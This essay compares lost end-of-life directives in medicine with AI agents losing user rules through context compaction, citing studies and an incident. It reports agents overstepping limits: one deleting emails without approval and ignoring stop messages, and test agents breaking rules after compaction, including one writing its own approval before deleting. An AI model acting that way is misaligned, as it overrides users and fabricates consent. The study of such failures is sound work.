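# Why patients' standing directives get lost between care settings, and what this teaches about AI agents

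## Standing directives in medicine and in AI agents

A standing directive is an instruction that a person gives once to govern later decisions until they change or withdraw it. Patients leave standing directives about the treatment they want or refuse near the end of life. Users also leave them for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools on a user's behalf, such as reading a mailbox and sending replies. Both kinds of directive have to survive transfers, which are points where responsibility passes to someone or something working from a different record, such as a new hospital, agent, session or vendor.

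Mr. Hale, a hypothetical 81-year-old patient with advanced lung disease, tells his hospital doctor that he never wants a breathing tube, and she enters an order to that effect. He then moves to a nursing home whose staff cannot see the hospital's records. Three nights later he struggles to breathe, a nurse calls an ambulance, and the crew finds no instruction and inserts a breathing tube.

In an invented example, Ms. Nair, who lets flats for a living, has an AI agent working through her inbox. She types "never send anything until I approve it" at the start, and for two hours the agent drafts replies and waits. Then the conversation grows too long for the model, and the software replaces it with a summary. The summary lists the tenants still waiting for an answer but leaves out her rule, and the agent sends eleven emails without her approval.

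Nobody in either case decided to overrule the instruction. It just wasn't in the record that the next decision came from.

### The medical instruments

American patients have four main instruments, and state laws on them vary. Two of the four are parts of an advance directive, a legal document in which a person states treatment wishes or names a decision-maker for a time when they cannot speak for themselves. The living will states the person's wishes about treatments such as ventilators, feeding tubes and cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) (Carr and Luth, *Advance Care Planning*, 2017). The other part appoints the decision-maker, called a surrogate. A single form can do both.

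The National Cancer Institute's *Advance Directives* notes that most states require a witness when a patient signs an advance directive. No doctor has to see it. The directive has no effect while the patient can still decide, and even afterwards a physician must interpret it before it takes effect, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Capturing Treatment Preferences for End-of-Life Care* (2015). Interpretation can be hard because patients may have written their living wills years before the illness. If the patient named no surrogate, most states supply one from a ranked list that starts with the spouse, then adult children and siblings.

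The third instrument is the code status order, which a doctor signs and which records in the hospital chart whether to attempt resuscitation or intubation (putting in a breathing tube). *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* describes how this works at Stanford's hospital, where the attending physician interprets the patient's preferences and picks from four options: full code, which sets no limits; partial code, which rules out particular measures; do not resuscitate; and comfort care. The order takes effect immediately, but only inside the institution. Massachusetts General Hospital requires a code status order at every admission, according to *Evaluating disparities in code status designation among patients admitted with COVID-19*, so a returning patient needs a new one. *The POLST Paradigm* (Dunn, Tolle and colleagues, 2007) points out that a physician's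 orders at a nursing home usually have no authority in the ambulance or at the hospital. Mr. Hale had the same problem in the opposite direction.

An advance directive can go anywhere with the patient, but it isn't an order that an ambulance crew can follow. A code status order does give staff exact instructions, though it applies only inside the hospital. The fourth instrument, the portable medical order, addresses both problems. Also called a POLST (originally "Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment"; some states say MOLST), it is a clinician-signed order about life-sustaining treatment that every care setting is meant to follow.

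A health professional completes the POLST form after talking with the patient. The clinician's signature activates it, and many states also ask for the patient's or surrogate's signature, according to *Use of the Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment Program* (Hickman, Keevern and Hammes, 2015). The form takes effect immediately. It is for people who are seriously ill or frail; National POLST's *Who is a POLST form for?* advises healthy people to write an advance directive instead. The form covers CPR and other decisions, such as whether to take the patient to hospital, and a patient can use it to request full treatment as well as to refuse treatment. A patient cannot use it to appoint a surrogate. However, an existing surrogate may complete, change or void a POLST in most states but may not do so with an advance directive, according to a chart from the Montana Department of Labor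 and Industry's *Advance Care Planning*.

### Why Oregon created POLST

POLST grew out of a case presented at a statewide meeting on medical ethics in 1990, according to Patrick Dunn, who chaired the Oregon task force behind the form and recounts its origin in *Put it in pink if you want it to be followed*. Staff from long-term care facilities described a man with an advance directive whom they had sent to a hospital, where he received interventions that turned out to be against his wishes. Others at the meeting recognised the problem from their own patients.

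Ambulance crews were a large part of the reason for creating the POLST. Dunn explains that crews could not act on an advance directive, so they began whatever their protocol called for while trying to reach a physician who could tell them how to apply the document. "The POLST gives that in advance," Dunn said. The summary of a medical journal article, *The problems with physician orders for life-sustaining treatment* (2016), describes the original aim more narrowly, as giving crews the legal authority not to attempt CPR on patients who had asked them not to.

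The first version was the Medical Treatment Coversheet. Researchers tested it with focus groups, hypothetical cases and nursing homes, and the task force revised and renamed it. Most accounts put the start of the programme in 1991, but *Paramedic use of the Physician Order for Life-Sustaining Treatment (POLST)* (Breyre, Sporer and colleagues, 2022) dates the form's design to 1994, and *Document ensures directions are followed* (Relias Media) dates its use from 1995. These probably describe different stages of the same work. The task force also had to get the state's board of medical examiners to adjust the rules of practice for first responders, so that crews would be obliged to honour a valid order.

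### How an agent receives a directive

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model takes in text and produces text, which can include a request to use a tool, such as "search the inbox for unpaid rent". The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and passes it all back to the model for the next step. At each step, the model can work only from what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which is limited in size. A directive can therefore influence a step only if its words are in the window at that step, or if the software enforces it separately.

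Three ordinary events change what is in the context window. One is the end of a session, a continuous run of work with the agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each new session starts with a fresh context window.

Another is compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier history with a shorter summary when the window fills. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how the model in Claude Code summarises its own history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". A standing directive fits that description, since it may have no bearing on the work for hours and then matter a great deal.

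The last is a handoff, the message one agent uses to pass a task to another. The receiving agent often starts with an empty context window, so its only information about the user's wishes is what the message includes.

Users can give an agent a standing directive in roughly four ways, and these events affect each one differently. The example here is Claude Code; other vendors' products may not work the same way.

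A chat message is the easiest way to give an AI agent a standing instruction, but the instruction is also the most easily lost, because it exists only in the conversation. An instruction file is plain text that the software loads at the start of a session. After compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary, Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk. A rule in that file therefore comes back word for word, while a rule given only in chat depends on what the summary keeps.

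Persistent memory is information an AI product stores about a user and can use in later sessions. In Claude Code, the model selects what to save and writes the notes itself, though a user can also ask it to remember something.

Anthropic describes instruction files and memory as "context, not enforced configuration", meaning that the model is given them to follow, with no guarantee that it will. With a saved permission setting, the software blocks a forbidden action even if the model attempts it. A preferences box works like an instruction file if the software only adds its text to the start of each conversation, even if the box appears in a settings menu.

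### The chain of links

Mr. Hale's directive and Ms. Nair's had to go through the same steps. Someone has to record the directive, and it has to travel with the patient or the task. Whoever takes over has to find it, understand it, trust it and act on it. The examples in this table are invented.

| Link | A break for a patient | A break for an agent's user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record | The patient tells a relative, and nobody writes it down | The user types it in chat, and no file or memory keeps it |
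| Travel | The form stays in a binder at the nursing home | The handoff to a second agent omits it |
| Find | The form is in the chart, and the crew has no time to search | The rule sits in a file that the agent never opens |
| Understand | "No heroic measures" leaves a doctor guessing about a ventilator | "Don't send anything" leaves open whether a calendar invitation counts |
| Trust | A doctor doubts an old photocopy | The agent gets the rule second-hand, with no sign that it came from the user |
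| Act | A son objects, and the team treats anyway | The rule is in the context window, and the agent sends the email |

*Finding, understanding, and acting on CPR orders* (Miles, Catron and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version of this chain to analyse the printed POLST form. A responder must find the CPR order on the page, understand which physical condition triggers it, and act on it. This version starts with the form already in the responder's hands, so the longer chain is needed to cover the many things that can happen before then.

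A chain like this can fail often even when each link is reliable. If each of the six links works 95 times in 100, and they fail independently, a directive gets all the way through with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so more than a quarter of directives fail. The figure is only an illustration, because real links aren't independent (a signed form in a bright colour is easier to find and also easier to trust). But even without independence, the whole chain can't be more reliable than its weakest link. If ambulance crews see only half of all forms, clearer wording can't get more than half of them honoured.

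For agents, it helps to distinguish between whether a directive is still in the record the agent works from (retention) and whether the agent obeys it (compliance). Ms. Nair's rule failed on retention. It was missing from the summary, so a more obedient model working from the same summary could well have sent the same eleven emails.

### Why the default decides

When nobody finds a directive, the default in emergency medicine is usually full treatment. National POLST explains that without clear instructions, responders must try everything possible to keep the patient alive. An AI agent usually carries on with its task when a directive is missing.

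A lost directive looks the same as one that never existed. Most people have no form, so when the crew at Mr. Hale's bedside sees none, nothing prompts them to look for one, and they treat him by default. This happens whichever link broke. Carr and Luth observe that continuing treatment is also the default when relatives and clinicians cannot agree on a plan.

Losing a directive therefore harms only people whose wishes differ from the default, meaning those who refused a treatment or told an agent not to do something. A patient who requested full treatment on a POLST form will probably get it whether or not the crew finds the form. A user who tells an agent to go ahead without asking loses little when a summary omits the instruction.

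Georgiou and Georgiou (2019), in *A critical review of the factors leading to cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, trace medicine's default of attempting CPR to 1960, when doctors reported a way of massaging the heart without opening the chest. Its pioneers meant it for sudden events such as drowning, electric shock or trouble under anaesthesia, and wrote that reviving a patient with irreparable damage to a vital organ had no medical or moral justification. But anyone could learn the technique, speed mattered, and training spread to ambulance crews and then to the public. Bystanders cannot judge who will benefit, so the sensible rule for them is to try. Georgiou and Georgiou accept this, but they object to the same rule inside American hospitals, where doctors have already evaluated the patient and still need consent to withhold CPR.

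There is still a reasonable case for resuscitating by default in an emergency. A team that resuscitates someone by mistake can stop treatment later, though the mistake causes real suffering, whereas a team that wrongly withholds resuscitation cannot undo the error. An AI agent's default often leans toward waiting instead. Waiting usually delays the task, but a sent email or a deleted file may be impossible to undo. The agent's default is also much easier to change, since a developer can have the software ask before any step it can't reverse.

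### Where patient and user differ

The clearest difference is that an AI agent's user can usually answer a question. Many dying patients can't communicate when the decision comes, which is why advance directives and surrogates exist. The agent could have asked Ms. Nair by sending a notification. An agent is much less useful if it interrupts forty times an hour or stops overnight work to wait for an answer, but it can usually ask when in doubt, and clinicians often can't.

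Copying a directive is also easy for software. Getting Mr. Hale's order to the nursing home takes a shared records system, or someone who remembers to send a sheet of paper. A program can put Ms. Nair's seven words into every summary and handoff with very little effort. There is a limit to how much text a model can follow, though. Anthropic advises keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence.

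Clinicians are licensed, so Oregon could change what ambulance crews had to do by going to the board that wrote their rules. AI agents have no licence and no such board, so any duty has to fall on the companies and people who build and run them.

On the other hand, Ms. Nair could have enforced her rule with a setting that blocks the mail tool until she approves, and no similar control exists for a paramedic. Such a block works well for "never send", but much less well for "don't send anything that would upset a tenant", because something still has to read the draft and judge whether it would.

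## Why patients' documents are missing or unseen on arrival

A doctor or an ambulance crew can lack a patient's directive for three reasons. The patient may never have written one. The patient may have written one that nobody sent, and it sits at home or in another clinic's files. Or the document may have reached the hospital or ambulance service, but the person giving treatment couldn't find it.

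Like bedside staff, researchers often can't tell these three problems apart. The easiest thing to count is whether the hospital's record contains a document, and an empty record is consistent with all three. But each needs a different remedy, since a better search screen won't find a form the patient left at home, and sending forms more reliably won't help someone who never filled one in.

### How many documents exist and how many arrive

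Most emergency patients have no document setting out their wishes, and most of those who have one arrive without it. In *Advance directives in the emergency department*, Weber, Hübner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 22 studies covering 33,664 patients, excluding documents that only name a decision-maker. In studies of adults of all ages, between 19.9% and 27.8% of patients said they had a document. Staff had one available for at most 6.8% of patients. In five studies that measured both ownership and availability, at most 11.6% of existing documents were available.

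Between 2.6% and 79% of older patients had a document, depending on the study, and between 1.1% and 48.8% had one available. Some of this variation comes from how studies defined "geriatric" patients, since one included everyone over 60 and another looked at nursing home residents. Some comes from differences between institutions. One study in the review found that documents were available for none of the patients from some nursing homes and for 94% of those from others. In another, 97.6% of nursing home residents who had a document had it available in the emergency department, so low availability elsewhere is not inevitable.

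A shared computer system doesn't close the gap by itself. *Availability of Advance Care Planning Documentation for Older Emergency Department Patients* (2017) covered 104 older patients at an American academic hospital. Of these, 59% said they had completed some kind of planning document, but only 13% had a current code status or any other current document in the electronic record. Among patients whose primary care doctor used the same record system as the hospital, the share was 19%. Perhaps the doctor never received a copy, or nobody scanned it, but the study can't show what happened to the documents patients said they had completed.

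Russell, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Code Status Documentation Availability and Accuracy Among Emergency Patients with End-stage Disease*, timed the search for patients' code status documents. They studied 85 patients at a Canadian teaching hospital who had conditions such as metastatic cancer or kidney failure needing dialysis. For each patient, a researcher followed the steps that an experienced emergency doctor would take with a dying patient who couldn't speak. He first read any papers that had come with the patient, then checked the scanned forms linked from an icon on the front page of the electronic record, and then read two years of discharge summaries and clinic reports. He stopped after 15 minutes, on the reasoning that a later answer is no use during a resuscitation.

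He found nothing for 54 of the 85. When the document had come with the patient or was behind the icon, he had the answer within a minute. When it was somewhere in the summaries and reports, he took more than four minutes on average, which is a long time if the patient's heart has stopped.

Russell and colleagues also interviewed 32 of the patients or their surrogates. Twenty said that they did not want resuscitation, but the search had found no document for ten of those. Twelve patients said they had an advance directive, but only one had brought it. This may be partly because 14 of the 32 did not know that staff would attempt resuscitation unless they had instructions not to, from a document or a surrogate. Someone who doesn't know this has little reason to carry a directive. As Russell and colleagues point out, when a search finds no document, it is still unclear whether anyone ever discussed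 resuscitation with the patient, and the interviews don't resolve this for the ten cases.

Some patients' refusals are never written down, and only their families remember them. *Unwanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation against patients' "Do Not Attempt Resuscitation" orders*, a review of Japanese practice, describes a study of 124 patients at a teaching hospital. None had a signed order against resuscitation, although the families of 113 confirmed that there was a verbal one. In another study in the review, 270 people had known orders against resuscitation, and 15 had the document with them when their heart stopped. The other 255 may include people whose orders were never written down, as well as people who had a document but weren't carrying it.

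### The Johns Hopkins readmissions

Studying patients whose wishes a hospital has already recorded can remove most of this doubt. Turnbull, Ning and colleagues (2019), in *Demonstrating the impact of POLST forms on hospital care*, started with 1,507 adults who left Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore with an active order against resuscitation, intubation or both. Within 30 days, 124 of them had an unplanned readmission to the same hospital. All 124 had therefore had a refusal in force, with a physician's support, within the previous month or so.

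These patients' hospital orders had ended with their first stay. Maryland's portable medical order, the MOLST, is meant to remain in effect after that, and state law required staff to complete one for patients going to places such as nursing homes and hospices. But the hospital's electronic record did not include MOLST forms, and the hospital honoured a form only if the patient or a surrogate produced a valid physical copy. A Johns Hopkins doctor could sign a form before a patient went home, and a colleague at the same hospital might be unable to see it when the patient came back.

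Thirty of the 124 patients presented a valid form. Turnbull and colleagues could not tell how many of the other 94 had one at home. Hospital staff had entered a reminder to complete a form for 69% of the original 1,507 patients, which suggests that many did, though a reminder doesn't show that the form was completed. So even this careful design doesn't separate patients who never had a form from those who left theirs behind, but it does show that the refusal itself had existed.

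The researchers then measured how long each patient waited for a new order against resuscitation or intubation. Until a doctor wrote one, the patient would have received both by default.

| Patient's situation at readmission | Median wait with a form | Median wait without a form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could communicate, or had a surrogate present (112 patients) | 16.4 hours | 25.4 hours |
| Could not communicate and was alone (12 patients) | 1.2 hours | 21.2 or 27.1 hours |

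The bottom right cell has two figures because the paper's abstract gives 27.1 hours and its results section gives 21.2, with no explanation of the difference. All five patients who had a form got a new order within three hours, while two of the seven without a form got no new order during their stay.

The groups had only five and seven patients, though, so one or two different patients could have changed these medians by hours. Patients also weren't randomly assigned to have a form, and those who arrived with the right one may have come from better-organised nursing homes. The result fits the way the hospital worked, which is a reason to believe the direction of the effect, but its size is unreliable.

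Mr. Hale, who was struggling to breathe with no relative beside him, would have been in this group. Turnbull and colleagues argue that these are the people a portable order is really for. The group made up about one in ten of the readmitted patients, so statewide figures on life support would hardly change even if the forms worked perfectly.

The patients who could speak, or had someone to speak for them, also waited a long time, and the nine-hour difference between those with and without a form could be chance (P = 0.10). Some may have agreed to try intensive treatment for a day or two, or perhaps nobody asked them. The data don't show which explanation is right, but Turnbull and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that hospitals don't routinely ask elderly patients about code status on admission.

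The study measures how long patients were exposed to the default, not how many received treatment they had refused. No patient died before getting an order or going home. The share admitted to intensive care did not differ clearly between patients with and without a form.

### Documents left in another office

Panozzo, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Communication of advance care planning decisions*, checked whether planning documents missing from a hospital's system existed in general practice files. They began with 406 patients aged 75 or over who had died in a large regional hospital in Victoria, Australia. For 309 of them, the hospital's system showed no alert for a planning document. The researchers asked 35 nearby general practices for access to the patients' files, and 17 agreed, which let them examine the records of 144 of the 309.

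Twenty-one of the 144 files contained at least one document that had not produced an alert at the hospital. In 17 of those, the only documents were ones appointing a decision-maker. The other four contained a written statement of the patient's wishes that had not produced an alert.

This loss is much smaller than 309 missing alerts might suggest, and it points to "never written" as the main cause in this group, but it is probably an undercount. Panozzo and colleagues did not check nursing home records, although about a fifth of the 144 patients had lived in a nursing home, and lawyers and families may have held other documents. They also relied on the alert instead of reading the full hospital records, so a document could have been in the hospital's files without an alert. Their study is good for determining whether a document existed, but less good for determining whether the practice never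 sent it or the hospital received it and failed to flag it.

A practice might fail to send a patient's document because its records had no electronic link to the hospital's. The practice could fax, email or post the document, or the patient could bring it. Australia had a national online health record that could hold such documents, but in March 2020 only 0.11% of its accounts contained one.

Panozzo and colleagues compare their results with a 2015 review by Oulton, Rhodes and colleagues, which they quote as finding that 21% to 53% of patients had completed a directive and that emergency departments had between 1% and 44% of those directives in their records. The 53% is probably wrong. Weber and colleagues checked the original study and found that it reported 22%, and that 53 was the number of patients. The error makes directives look more common than they were, so anyone who uses the higher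 figure will blame missing documents too much on failures to transfer them and too little on people not writing them.

Nursing homes have the same trouble when they receive patients. In *Implementation of Physician Orders for Life Sustaining Treatment in Nursing Homes*, Wenger, Citko and colleagues (2012) surveyed 546 California nursing homes in 2010, about 18 months after the state introduced the POLST, and just over half replied. Of those that replied, 62.1% reported difficulty retrieving original POLST forms from other facilities, the most common difficulty on the questionnaire. Only 6.5% reported trouble following the orders on a form, and 5.9% reported trouble getting ambulance crews to follow them.

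The 62.1% is a share of nursing homes, not of missing forms, and a home could report difficulty after one bad experience. The question was also about originals, and some homes may have had a copy. But the finding does show a weakness of paper. An original can be in only one place, so if someone forgets to send it with the patient, the next facility has to ask for it.

Ambulance staff in Belgium have a similar impression. Lemoyne, Van Bastelaere and colleagues (2024), in *Emergency physicians’ and nurses’ perception on the adequacy of emergency calls*, asked 192 emergency physicians and nurses how often advance directives were available when they were called to nursing homes. The average answer was very close to "almost never". The respondents had a low opinion of nursing homes (95% thought the staff's competence inadequate), which may have biased their recollections. When no directive was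 available, they also couldn't have known whether the resident had ever written one.

### Paper in the home and files that crews cannot open

Campling, Anstee and colleagues (2026) examine the search for a document much more closely in *Investigating the impact of ambulance service models on paramedic delivery*. They interviewed 101 patients, relatives and health workers in the areas of three English ambulance services and read a small number of ambulance records. Two of the three services could store patients' planning documents in their own electronic systems, which might let crews know what a patient wanted before arriving.

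Patients and relatives in both areas said crews still looked for a paper form in the home, often one recording a decision against CPR. In one area, crews did this because the document wasn't in the electronic system, they doubted it was current, or they wanted to see the original. The form could be hard to find, and a palliative care clinician said that "half the time the patients don't know where it is".

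The other service with electronic storage held about half of all the no-CPR forms for its population, and had that many only because its palliative care team had been encouraging surgeries and hospitals to send them. The system flagged the patient's file, but crews on the road couldn't open it, so a clinician in the dispatch centre had to do it for them. One focus group member described arriving with the thought, "we know there's one, it's on file, but where is it?" Crews still have to check the date on the form, even though they can't see it themselves.

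All three causes occurred in this one service. Health workers there said that often nobody had done any planning with the patient, that about half of the existing no-CPR forms had not reached the ambulance service, and that crews couldn't see the forms that had. The patients and relatives, however, said they did have documents. This disagreement probably comes from who took part, since the researchers recruited patients mainly through hospices and spoke to only three patients and relatives in this area.

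The third service had no electronic store for planning documents. A hospital consultant with access to the hospital's records, several hospices' systems and a shared care record described working "as a detective" for crews who called for help. Crews could get the information in these systems only by reaching someone with the right logins.

Campling and colleagues don't give a failure rate, and interviews like these can't provide one. They add to the counts by distinguishing between storing a document and getting it to the person who needs it. A researcher counting stored forms would have counted as available the half that this service held, and so would the service.

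### Lost inside one hospital's record

A document can also go missing within a single hospital. *Use of advance directives for nursing home residents in the emergency department* (2008) compared seven places in the hospital record where information about a directive might appear, for 40 patients who had come from nursing homes. The seven places seldom agreed, so clinicians who looked in different places could find different answers.

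Electronic records can keep everything in one place, but only if staff put it there. At the San Francisco Veterans Affairs Medical Center, the front page of each patient's record had a central area for notes about future care. *Advance Care Planning Documentation Practices and Accessibility in the Electronic Health Record* (Walker, McMahan and colleagues, 2018) examined the records of 414 older patients there and found that 138 had a documented discussion of their wishes. For 76 of those, the discussion was only in the free text of an ordinary note, where a doctor would have to search for it. Social workers had put 58 of their 75 discussions in the central area, while primary care clinicians had put one of their 49 there.

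Someone had written these discussions down, so Walker and colleagues can identify failures to find these records far more clearly than a study that counts empty fields can. They can't see documents that never reached the medical center.

Their most worrying result concerns 27 patients who had completed a form and later told a clinician something different. For 19 of them, the newer wishes were recorded only in free text. These 19 included all nine patients who now wanted more treatment than their form specified. Losing an update like this can be more dangerous than losing the whole directive. With no directive, the patient would get full treatment by default, but a doctor who finds the old form and has no reason to suspect it is out of date could withhold treatment the patient now wants.

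Walker and colleagues also found 88 patients whose advance directives refused resuscitation or intubation. Two of them had a matching active order, and two had a POLST. Some of the missing orders may not be failures, because these were outpatients living with chronic illness, and a living will often describes a future condition that hasn't arrived. Walker and colleagues still think an order should accompany such a refusal so that other care settings can honour it.

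Automated searches of records can miss wishes that were written down. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Low rates of structured advance care planning documentation in electronic health records*, searched the records of 187,690 patients aged 65 or over at Stanford's clinics. They looked in six standard places, including scanned documents, the diagnosis list and a field for the surrogate's name, and found an entry for 4.2% of patients. The other patients may still have discussed their wishes, because the search did not cover free text, which holds 70% to 80% of such documentation according to an estimate the paper cites. The 4.2% measures how often a computer, or a doctor in a hurry, could find something in a predictable place.

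*Absence of Medical Record Documentation of Advance Care Planning Status* (Eygnor, Allen and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,321 visits to nine Pennsylvania emergency departments by patients at high risk of dying, identified either by a computer model's prediction or by admission to intensive care. The record contained no POLST in 95.8% of visits and no living will in 94.6%.

The first version of the researchers' automated count included forms that the hospitals didn't have. Staff could tick a box to record that they had asked the patient about a document, and the program counted the tick as the document itself. The researchers found the mistake by checking a sample of records by hand, and corrected it. The corrected count still doesn't show why a form was missing. It would have counted a POLST as absent whether the patient didn't have one, had left it at home or had a daughter holding it in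 the waiting room.

Adding more copies to the record can also introduce contradictions. Russell and colleagues came across a patient whose accompanying papers specified full resuscitation, the opposite of what the electronic record showed and the patient said. *Partial Codes Risk Whole Confusion* describes 12 children and young adults whose hospital orders ruled out some resuscitation measures and allowed others. Hospital policy required staff to scan a portable order form into the record at the same time. But 67% of the patients had no such form in their record, and two had a form specifying full treatment, which contradicted the limits in their hospital orders. Twelve patients from one hospital can't show how common this is, but either of those two forms could have misled the next clinician.

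Even a document that is easy to find doesn't help if nobody looks for it. *Translation of patients’ advance directives in intensive care units*, a review of 17 studies, includes a survey in which 91% of healthcare workers did not regularly check for advance directives.

### Orders that end with each hospital stay

Code status orders are designed to expire at the end of a stay, and there is a reasonable case for making doctors write a new one at each admission. A patient may have agreed to an order during a crisis, then recovered and changed their mind, and a forgotten order could stop staff from resuscitating them. But if no one discusses code status at the next admission, the patient's refusal of resuscitation is lost without anyone having decided to remove it.

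*Do-Not-Attempt-Cardiopulmonary-Resuscitation (DNACPR) decisions in patients admitted through the emergency department* (Piscator, Göransson and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Doctors there must fill out a form for every decision against CPR, and staff start CPR if there is no form. The researchers found 577 cases in which a patient had gone home with such a decision and later came back through the emergency department. Doctors made the same decision again in 388 of these cases, but in 186 (32%) the decision was gone.

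Only four of those 186 patients had a new form with an instruction to attempt CPR, and the other 182 had no form at all. Piscator and colleagues say they can't tell whether the doctors had reconsidered and decided against a new form or had not considered the matter. But changes of this kind were rare within a single stay. CPR status changed in 126 of the nearly 2,800 admissions in which staff completed a form about CPR, and most of the changes with a clear direction were towards refusing it. Patients sometimes improve between stays, which would explain part of the difference, but it seems unlikely to explain why a third of patients lost their decision, nearly all of them without any paperwork.

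The Johns Hopkins figures are similar. Of the 124 readmitted patients there, 36 (29%) never got a new order against resuscitation or intubation during the second stay, although all of them had one when they were discharged from the first.

In California the rate may be higher still. *Stability of Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders in Hospitalized Adults* (2021) used the state's discharge records from 2016 to 2018 to follow patients from one admission to the next and test whether it mattered which hospital they returned to. According to Piscator and colleagues, 45% of the orders were reversed on readmission, and the reversals were strongly associated with institutional factors, although patients' preferences had been expected to explain them. Discharge records can't show what a patient told a doctor, but if the orders were reversed mainly because patients changed their minds, the choice of hospital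 shouldn't matter so much.

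## Directives lost when an agent summarises its own history

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that an AI agent had deleted emails from her inbox without her approval. She wrote that she had asked the agent, an open-source assistant called OpenClaw that she ran on a Mac mini, to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026).

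Yue saw the deletions on her phone and, as her screenshot shows, typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. She had to run to the Mac mini to kill the processes. Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of deleted emails, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails, and Fortune (2026) quotes a trade fair speaker who believed the whole inbox was gone.

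Yue blamed compaction. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger a summary and, she said, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". Press reports repeat her explanation without reproducing the summary that could confirm it. Yue wasn't completely sure of it herself. When someone suggested that the agent might have had other instructions telling it to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something.

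The loss of the first instruction also doesn't explain why Yue's later messages failed, since she sent them while the deletions were under way. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her OpenClaw's built-in stop command is a plain "stop". None of the messages in her screenshot was exactly "stop".

### How compaction works

Compaction starts when a conversation reaches a set number of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads, each often a short word or part of a longer one. AWS's *Compaction*, a guide to running Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud, gives a default trigger of 150,000 tokens. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, triggers compaction at 90% of the context window. Everything the agent reads counts towards the total, so a large inbox can trigger compaction even if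 the user has typed only two sentences. Yue's test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success with it didn't show what compaction would do.

The software then asks a model for a summary, usually the same model that is doing the work. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two of the prompts in use. Anthropic's default prompt asks for whatever would help the model continue the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and doesn't mention the user's rules. OpenClaw uses the other, called the Pi prompt, which gives the model a template whose headings include goal, progress, next steps, and constraints and preferences. If Yue's agent was using this template, her instruction disappeared even though the summary had a place for it.

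Finally, the software replaces the old messages with the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option that keeps the last few turns word for word, but these don't include a rule from the start of a long session. Summaries are also very short. In tests by Wang and colleagues, histories of 100,000 tokens became summaries of about 350 to 860 tokens, and histories a tenth as long produced summaries of much the same size. A longer session therefore has more material to fit into the same space.

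Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that summaries lose rules because a model writing one concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules, though not correctly. For example, an agent clearing an inbox needs a record of which emails it has already read, but it can keep working after losing the instruction to ask first. They didn't test this hypothesis directly, though their results fit it. Anthropic advises developers to write their own summary prompt when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs, but this helps only if the developer knows in advance what the summary will drop.

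### The inbox experiment

Yue's case prompted Wang and colleagues to build a similar, repeatable test. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, a mailbox of 460 emails and tools for listing, reading and deleting them. The user's message asked for suggestions of what to delete and included the words "don't act until I tell you to". Only this instruction barred the agent from using the delete tool. The emails totalled about 157,000 tokens, and compaction happened at 100,000, so the agent couldn't read the whole mailbox without compaction. Afterwards a scripted user sent messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

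In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule. In one session, the agent's job was to suggest deletions, but the summary described it as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 that had lost the rule (37%). These percentages are rough because the researchers produced the 100 sessions from only 20 summaries, continuing each one five times with slightly different wording, so the 25 sessions with the rule came from just five summaries.

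Wang and colleagues also repeated the 100 continuations with the rule restated in the user's first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of them. In one, it wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked the user for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step.

The experiment has no comparison group of sessions that passed 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some of the 30 might have gone wrong anyway as the work got longer. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) deals with this problem by keeping the histories short. Chen gave seven models a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then some routine work, and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of trials.

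Chen also edited the summary by hand for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary. This is much better evidence than the inbox experiment that losing the rule causes violations, because only the rule's presence changed. But the 30% figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use, since Chen forced the summaries to be very short. Allowing 300 words instead of 15 reduced violations from 28% to 7%.

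Chen then had some models work from summaries that other models had written. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by DeepSeek's model. Each pairing had only 15 trials, but the gap is large, and it means that testing how well an agent follows instructions does little to predict what it will do with a bad summary. Where the rule was stated also mattered. A rule in the system message, which is text from the developer that the software leaves out of compaction, lost none of its effect. When the same rule came from the user, the share of trials with violations was 50 percentage points higher after compaction than before.

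### How many directives survive a summary

Wang and colleagues then measured retention with a larger set of tests, called ConPACT. They wrote 15 standing directives, including "Don't write my phone number into any file" and an instruction to use metric units. They inserted each directive into 50 long histories of ordinary chat, 50 of agents using tools and 50 of agents doing online research. After compaction, another model judged whether the summary still contained the directive. A human checked 50 of the verdicts and agreed with all of them.

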